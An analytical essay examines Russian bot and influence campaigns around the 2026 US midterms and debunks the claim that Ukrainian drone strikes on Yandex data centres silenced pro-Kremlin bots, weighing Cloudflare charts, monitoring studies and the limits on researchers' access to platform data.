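In September, Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, gave journalists 16 fake videos in which well-known actors seemed to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported that at least eight posts on X had carried the videos, two per post. Antibot4Navalny attributes them to Matryoshka, a Russian operation named after the nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another.

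A month later, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the view counts of such posts, as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). In a summary reposted in Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg said that Matryoshka's bots created an "illusion of popularity". The clips were fabricated with the help of AI, but a bot that adds views doesn't need a language model because it doesn't write or answer anything.

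If bots account for 95,000 of a clip's 100,000 views, people watched it at most 5,000 times. A journalist who cites the public view count as evidence of the clip's reach repeats the operators' exaggeration.

Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, used bots that only passed on other accounts' posts. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a company that investigates such campaigns, describes more than 50 fake personas on X that posted in three waves between 7 and 9 October, mostly about the United States, Israel and France. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts in unrelated conversations. Each did so about once every 14 minutes, or about 80 posts a minute for the whole group. Alethea estimated the total at 150,000 posts or more and found that individual posts drew little authentic engagement.

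### What limits the campaigns besides ability

By late 2026, AI agents could carry out long tasks without help, including many that were harder than running a social media account. If campaigns remained crude, limits on what agents could do were probably not the only reason.

One limit is how long accounts last. Only about 38,000 of Doppelgänger's estimated 150,000 quotations were still visible on 10 October, because X had suspended accounts. If IntelEye's figures are right, nine in ten of its purchased accounts did not work, though it is unclear from Sellek's published comments whether the platforms had blocked them or the seller had supplied bad ones. Agents can open replacements, but these start with no followers or history, which makes them look more suspicious.

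Mass-producing social media accounts has become an industry. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they were older. The accounts were part of a fraud investigation, but an influence operation could use the same kind of accounts.

Meta argues that its defences still work against AI because they rely on behaviour and technical traces, which are harder to disguise than text. It says these signals identified the networks in its report, although it found one of them after OpenAI had shared information. A list of networks that Meta caught also cannot show how many it missed. The Iranian network had gained 79,400 followers before its removal, so it had evidently operated for some time.

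Better personas do not solve the problem of reaching an audience. One Russian network in Meta's report invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with an index that supposedly measured the sovereignty of states. The operators used AI to produce profile photos, biographies and research articles for its supposed analysts, as well as videos of them talking. They spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. About 200 accounts followed the network's Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts, so the advertising cost at least $16 per follower. OpenAI investigated what appears to be the same campaign, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes its construction as elaborate and its audiences as relatively small.

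A larger following may not help much either. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) covered an earlier Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages, whose personas had detailed life stories and AI-generated photos. About 41,000 accounts followed them on Instagram, but real users hardly engaged with their posts. No one has compared, for any of these campaigns, the opinions of people who saw the posts with those of similar people who did not. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accordingly treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, while accepting that AI can improve both their quantity and their quality.

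Operators may also not want the extra accounts and posts that agents could produce. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that the Russian and Chinese accounts it tracks on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, while the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company, which sells analysis of such operations, concludes that the operators are probably using AI to write better posts and are not widely using agents to open accounts.

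The fall in output is hard to reconcile with fears of a flood of AI-generated content, but the number of accounts is weaker evidence about agents. If agents opened 1,000 accounts a month and X suspended as many, the total would not change. Operators could also have replaced employees with agents without adding accounts, and if AI has made some accounts harder to recognise, the company's count would omit them. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) shows that at least one established Chinese operation was still active just before the midterms.

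Some operators use AI to help with planning but keep control of the plan. DiResta writes that Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Drafting doctrine is a higher-level task than writing comments, but the operators can still reject the draft.

Other campaigns reach people through accounts that already have an audience. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Warren discuss a new study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and spreads them through social media influencers. The study followed 11 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had supposedly bought, such as a yacht and a Bugatti. Before each story appeared, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with the item, so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting posts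 that contained both words. In the week after its launch, a story made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

This is better evidence of an effect than follower counts, because people would hardly have started writing about Zelenskyy and a Bugatti without the campaign. But posts that mock or debunk the story also contain both words, and some posts may have come from bots. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, which may have spread further than the campaign's average story. Linvill argues that the operators want to change what people talk about, not what they believe, and that politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. The researchers also tracked Google searches for the stories, but neither posts nor searches can show whether any politician made that mistake.

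## The claim that strikes on Yandex silenced Russian bots

In October 2026, many people came to believe that Russia's bots had vanished. Ukrainian drones had just hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the company behind Russia's best-known search engine, and two charts seemed to show that the strikes had silenced the bots. One chart measured visits to websites, and the other had no known source. The Russian operations Matryoshka and Doppelgänger were posting about American politics at the time. Two Ukrainian teams later reported dips in suspicious or pro-Kremlin messages, but their comparisons do not establish that a drop in bot activity caused them.

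### From a forum to a security conference

The drones hit Sasovo on 8 October, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) reported that the Vladimir site had to stop work completely. ReputatioLab's *Yandex touché* (2026) lists more than 80 affected services, including the cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, and the interface that lets outside programs use YandexGPT, the company's language model.

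On 11 October people began sharing a chart from Cloudflare Radar, a public tool for following internet traffic, which showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to about 0.4% of its recent peak. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Yandex bot traffic nearly eliminated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* mentions only Yandex, but the article's web address contains the words "russian disinformation bot traffic", probably from an earlier headline. In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) stated that the drop had sharply reduced the activity of disinformation bots.

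The second chart appeared that morning on wenxuecity, a Chinese forum, according to ReputatioLab. It seemed to show a collapse in online support for the AfD, Germany's far-right party. By late afternoon Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had posted it on X, saying that messages supporting the party had fallen by 30% and then by 56%. "If confirmed, this is telling," he wrote. The next morning Le Parisien used "C'est révélateur" ("this is telling") in a headline. *Aus brennenden Rechenzentren in Russland wird kein Bot-Ausfall bei der AfD* (Reuter, 2026) lists Der Standard and Focus among the media that spread or supported the story. Other users said that accounts backing Reform UK and Donald Trump had also gone quiet.

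On 12 October President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the Warsaw Security Forum that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on many platforms because there were fewer bots. Within two days of the first posts making this claim, Lithuania's prime minister was arguing for more such strikes to protect elections, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*.

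### What Cloudflare counted

Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, so it can count the requests that reach them and estimate which ones come from software. The viral chart covered AS13238, a network that Yandex operates. Most of the network's automated requests came from the crawler that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine. When the servers stopped, the crawler stopped too, so the chart would have shown a drop whether or not Russia ran fake accounts.

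Holnburger describes the traffic in the chart as coming from "verified" bots, whose operators are known to Cloudflare. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), an ongoing check of the claim, says the chart shows all traffic that Cloudflare scores as likely automated. If Holnburger is right, the chart left out disguised accounts, because a propaganda operator would be very unlikely to register with Cloudflare. The chart could have included a few disguised accounts if America 2.0 is right.

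Software-run accounts on X would make up little or none of the traffic in the chart. ReputatioLab argues that they would not appear at all, because they post on X and don't visit websites. However, the software has to send its posts to X's servers, and those requests might be counted if it ran on a Yandex machine and the platform used Cloudflare. Even then, if 10,000 bots sent 100 requests each in a day while a crawler fetched a billion pages, the bots would account for 0.1% of the traffic. The researcher behind Antibot4Navalny told Allnutt that social media's share of such requests was negligible. Operators who pose as Americans also have good reason to route their connections through other countries.

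The chart also came with two percentages that are easy to mix up. Of the requests that Yandex's network was sending, 99.6% were automated and 0.4% came from people, and those shares can stay the same while the number of requests collapses. The fall to roughly 0.4% of the recent peak is a change in volume. Neither figure is a percentage of the accounts or posts on any social network.

Two other details count against the popular reading. According to ReputatioLab, the curve had already dipped and recovered in the week before the strikes, so if it tracked propaganda accounts, social media should have become calmer then too. Reuter found no clear fall in Cloudflare's figures for automated traffic from Russia as a whole.

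InternetUA mentions a similar drop in a separate network, AS200350, which belongs to Yandex's cloud business. This would have been a slightly better place to look for bots, because a bot operator could rent a server there. But a bank or an online shop could too, and the traffic figures don't separate bot traffic from theirs.

### A chart with no data behind it

The Cloudflare chart was authentic, but people misread it. The AfD chart was worse because it had no author and named no dataset, so nobody could tell which platforms it covered, how its maker had identified messages supporting the AfD, or which days the 56% fall was based on. A fall from 100 posts to 44 and a fall from 100,000 to 44,000 would both be 56%, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

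Even a properly documented fall in such messages would not have shown that bots had stopped, because the AfD has millions of voters, and they post more on some days than on others. Zdechovský later said the chart should have been checked more thoroughly, according to America 2.0's summary of a report by the Czech news site Novinky.

The British version of the claim relied on lower engagement with posts by Reform UK politicians on "Monday, 11 October". Crosscheck's *London Economic* (2026), a fact-check of the article that made this claim, rated it misleading. 11 October was a Sunday, not a Monday, and comparing it with a working day might have shown a difference in engagement even without the drone strikes.

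Much of the remaining support was people's impression that social media had become more pleasant. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, describes many reports of fewer hostile replies and suspicious accounts. But people who have heard that the bots are gone may notice a friendly afternoon and forget an equally friendly one earlier, so their impressions are hard to trust. Combs (2026), in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, reports experts' view that people had begun to see what they wanted to see.

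### Accounts that researchers already followed

A better test is to check whether accounts already linked to Russian operations stopped posting. Ksenia Iliuk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian monitoring company LetsData, said that the activity of the networks it tracks did not support the claim. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these networks kept to their usual weekly posting pattern after the strikes. One network that had earlier spread fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform with material about mobilisation.

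The weekly rhythm of posting matters because two of the three strikes fell on working days and the last on a Sunday. Sunday 11 October should be compared with earlier Sundays. If a network typically posts 10,000 times on a Friday and 6,000 times on a Sunday, comparing that Sunday with the Friday before would show a 40% drop that happens every week.

The investigation company Alethea was watching Doppelgänger during the same week. The operation's personas were still posting on 9 October, so at least one large Russian operation kept going after the first strike. X's suspensions had hidden most of its posts by 10 October, which is another reason somebody might have seen fewer bots that weekend.

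The results also depend on which accounts a researcher follows. Alethea's accounts belonged to a single operation. ReputatioLab examined 11,820 accounts that relay false stories, a much larger group that may include people who believe the stories but have no connection to any operation. If some of these accounts go silent for a weekend, their owners may simply be busy.

By 14 October, Crosscheck had concluded that no team tracking influence accounts had found a significant decline. It rated as false the claim that automated Russian accounts had virtually disappeared, and as unproven the broader idea that the strikes had materially weakened Russia's ability to run influence operations. This distinction is sensible because an operation that used YandexGPT to write its comments could have lost that tool when the service failed on 11 October, but it could also have switched to another model,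 as the Clemson network did in 2024. America 2.0 had also seen no credible report that any named Russian operation depended on Yandex.

### Two studies that found dips

The Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian state body, provided evidence on the other side a few days later. Texty's *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* (2026) summarises the Center's study of Facebook and Telegram accounts that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour. The Center followed 26 topics in Ukrainian online discussion from 6 to 12 October. The number of messages fell by 83.6% on 8 October, the day Sasovo stopped, and by 42.6% on 12 October, the day after the strike on Vladimir. The number of active accounts also fell.

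These accounts posted 83.6% fewer messages on 8 October than on 7 October, but by 10 and 11 October they were posting more than on 7 October. The Center concluded that such strikes may have a significant but short-lived effect on automated networks.

The timing on 8 October fits that conclusion, but the study began only two days before the first strike, so it included no earlier Thursday to compare with 8 October and no earlier Monday to compare with 12 October. No drop in bot activity followed the strike on Kaluga, Yandex's largest data centre. The Center suggests this was because the drones only partly damaged the site. That could be right, but such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the numbers.

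Inauthentic behaviour can also come from people rather than bots. A paid writer in Russia who lost a mobile connection would also have posted less, and ReputatioLab reports that the outage disrupted the mobile operator MegaFon. In Ukraine, Russia had struck at least eight large data centres in Kyiv since late September, and about 100,000 households there had lost internet access. Some of that disruption could show up in a study of Ukrainian discussions. The Center belongs to the state whose president had already announced the result, which is another reason to want its data published account by account.

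The Ukrainian group CAT-UA took a similar approach in a study that Vivdych (2026) covered in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* on 13 November. CAT-UA tracked pro-Kremlin messages on five topics. For three topics, the number of messages fell on both 8 and 11 October, the days when strikes halted the Sasovo and Vladimir centres. In the headline, Vivdych fairly describes these drops as "indirect signs of a partial dip".

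A fall in three topics out of five could be a coincidence. If messages on a topic are as likely to fall as to rise on any given day, the chance that they fall on two particular days is one in four. If the topics moved independently, at least three of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time. Topics tend to rise and fall together, since the same news can affect all of them, which makes the coincidence more likely. Very deep dips would be harder to explain by chance.

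CAT-UA's result should be compared with the same weekdays in earlier weeks, and with messages that the strikes should not have affected, such as posts by known human users about the same topics. The Sunday is a particular problem because people paid to post propaganda may take days off, as the Internet Research Agency's staff apparently did on public holidays.

The two studies agree about the dip on 8 October but not about the date of the second one. CAT-UA saw it on 11 October. The Center saw it on 12 October, and its count for 11 October was still higher than for 7 October. Different topics and platforms might explain this, but one would expect bots that lost their servers in the same strike to stop at about the same time.

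Counting messages by topic also leaves open who stopped writing them. Several different events would have produced a fall, and each would have left other traces:

| Possible reason for fewer messages | What else researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Bots lost their Yandex servers | Accounts run from Yandex stop, while similar accounts run from elsewhere continue |
| Paid writers lost their internet connection | Accounts run by hand stop as well |
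| A platform removed accounts | The profiles are gone and do not resume posting |
| People lost interest in the topic | Ordinary users also write less about it |
| The usual weekly pattern | The same fall appears in earlier weeks |
| A fault in data collection | Unrelated accounts seem to stop at the same moment |

### Evidence that would have settled it

On 12 October, America 2.0 listed four kinds of evidence that could change its low rating of the claim: a platform report tying a decline in a named operation to the outage, properly controlled posting counts for known accounts, proof that a named operation ran on Yandex, and information on whether any drop lasted after Yandex recovered. The last two would be less useful. Proof that an operation rented Yandex servers would show that the strikes could have hurt it, but it might have had spare servers elsewhere. Information on how long a drop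 lasted would matter only if other evidence had established that there was one.

The most convincing evidence would combine the first three. Suppose researchers know of 1,000 accounts that belong to one operation, and the platform's sign-in records show that 200 of them connect from Yandex. On the previous four Sundays, those 200 accounts averaged 4,000 posts a day and the other 800 averaged 16,000. On 11 October, the accounts on Yandex posted 800 times, a fall of 80%, and the rest posted 15,600 times, a fall of 2.5%. The usual Sunday lull, a change in the news or a national holiday would have affected both groups, so the strike would be by far the most likely cause.

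This calculation would take an afternoon, but the numbers are hard to get. Counting the posts requires bulk access to public posts, and working out the split between the two groups requires records that only the platform holds.

### Why outsiders could not check quickly

Until 2023, Twitter gave approved academics up to 10 million tweets a month for free, enough to follow 10,000 accounts posting 30 times a day. Much of the research on bots in elections relied on this kind of free data. When the company ended free access, teams without large budgets could no longer start counting as soon as something happened. Monitoring companies continued to publish findings, but readers often cannot repeat the work, as with commercial counts of fake accounts.

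*Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* (Heer, 2026) quotes DiResta, who sees the Yandex story as part of a wider problem. DiResta writes that claims about online manipulation have become harder to investigate as platforms have reduced access to data and the word "disinformation" has become politically contentious. Heer also worries that blaming foreign campaigns for hostility online places too little responsibility on platforms and local users.

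The European Union's Digital Services Act is supposed to give researchers another way to get platform data. It requires large platforms to assess systemic risks, which can include state-run bots that try to influence opinion abroad, and to report what they do about them. Article 40 lets researchers check some of this themselves. Paragraph 12 covers publicly visible data, such as posts and when they appeared, and paragraph 4 allows access to internal data under stricter conditions. In the example above, researchers could get the post counts under paragraph 12 and might get the sign-in records under paragraph 4.

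Holnburger writes that in practice the procedures suit planned research projects, often take a long time, and frequently end with the platform refusing the request. They don't help with a rumour that went from a Chinese forum to a French headline in about a day. By the time a request succeeds months later, some of the evidence may also be gone, as happened to Bail and colleagues when Twitter deleted the retweets they needed.

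In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the act requires. It was the first fine under the act. Ten months later Holnburger was still calling on authorities to hold platforms such as X to their responsibilities. The fine may change how X treats future requests, but it did not get anyone access to the posts from the week of the strikes.

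In November 2025, X began showing on profiles the country or region where an account is based. This can expose an account that claims to be Texan but posts from another continent, and people quickly used it to look for foreign accounts in American politics. The label does not show whether software runs the account, because people abroad can type their own posts and a program on a rented server in Ohio may be labeled American.

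The location label is of little use for the Yandex claim either. X warns that travel and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another place, can affect the location it shows. A bot on a Yandex server that connected through Warsaw might appear Polish both before and after the server burned. Looking only at accounts labelled as Russian would not solve this, because ordinary Russians also generally need a VPN to use the platform, which Russia has blocked since 2022.
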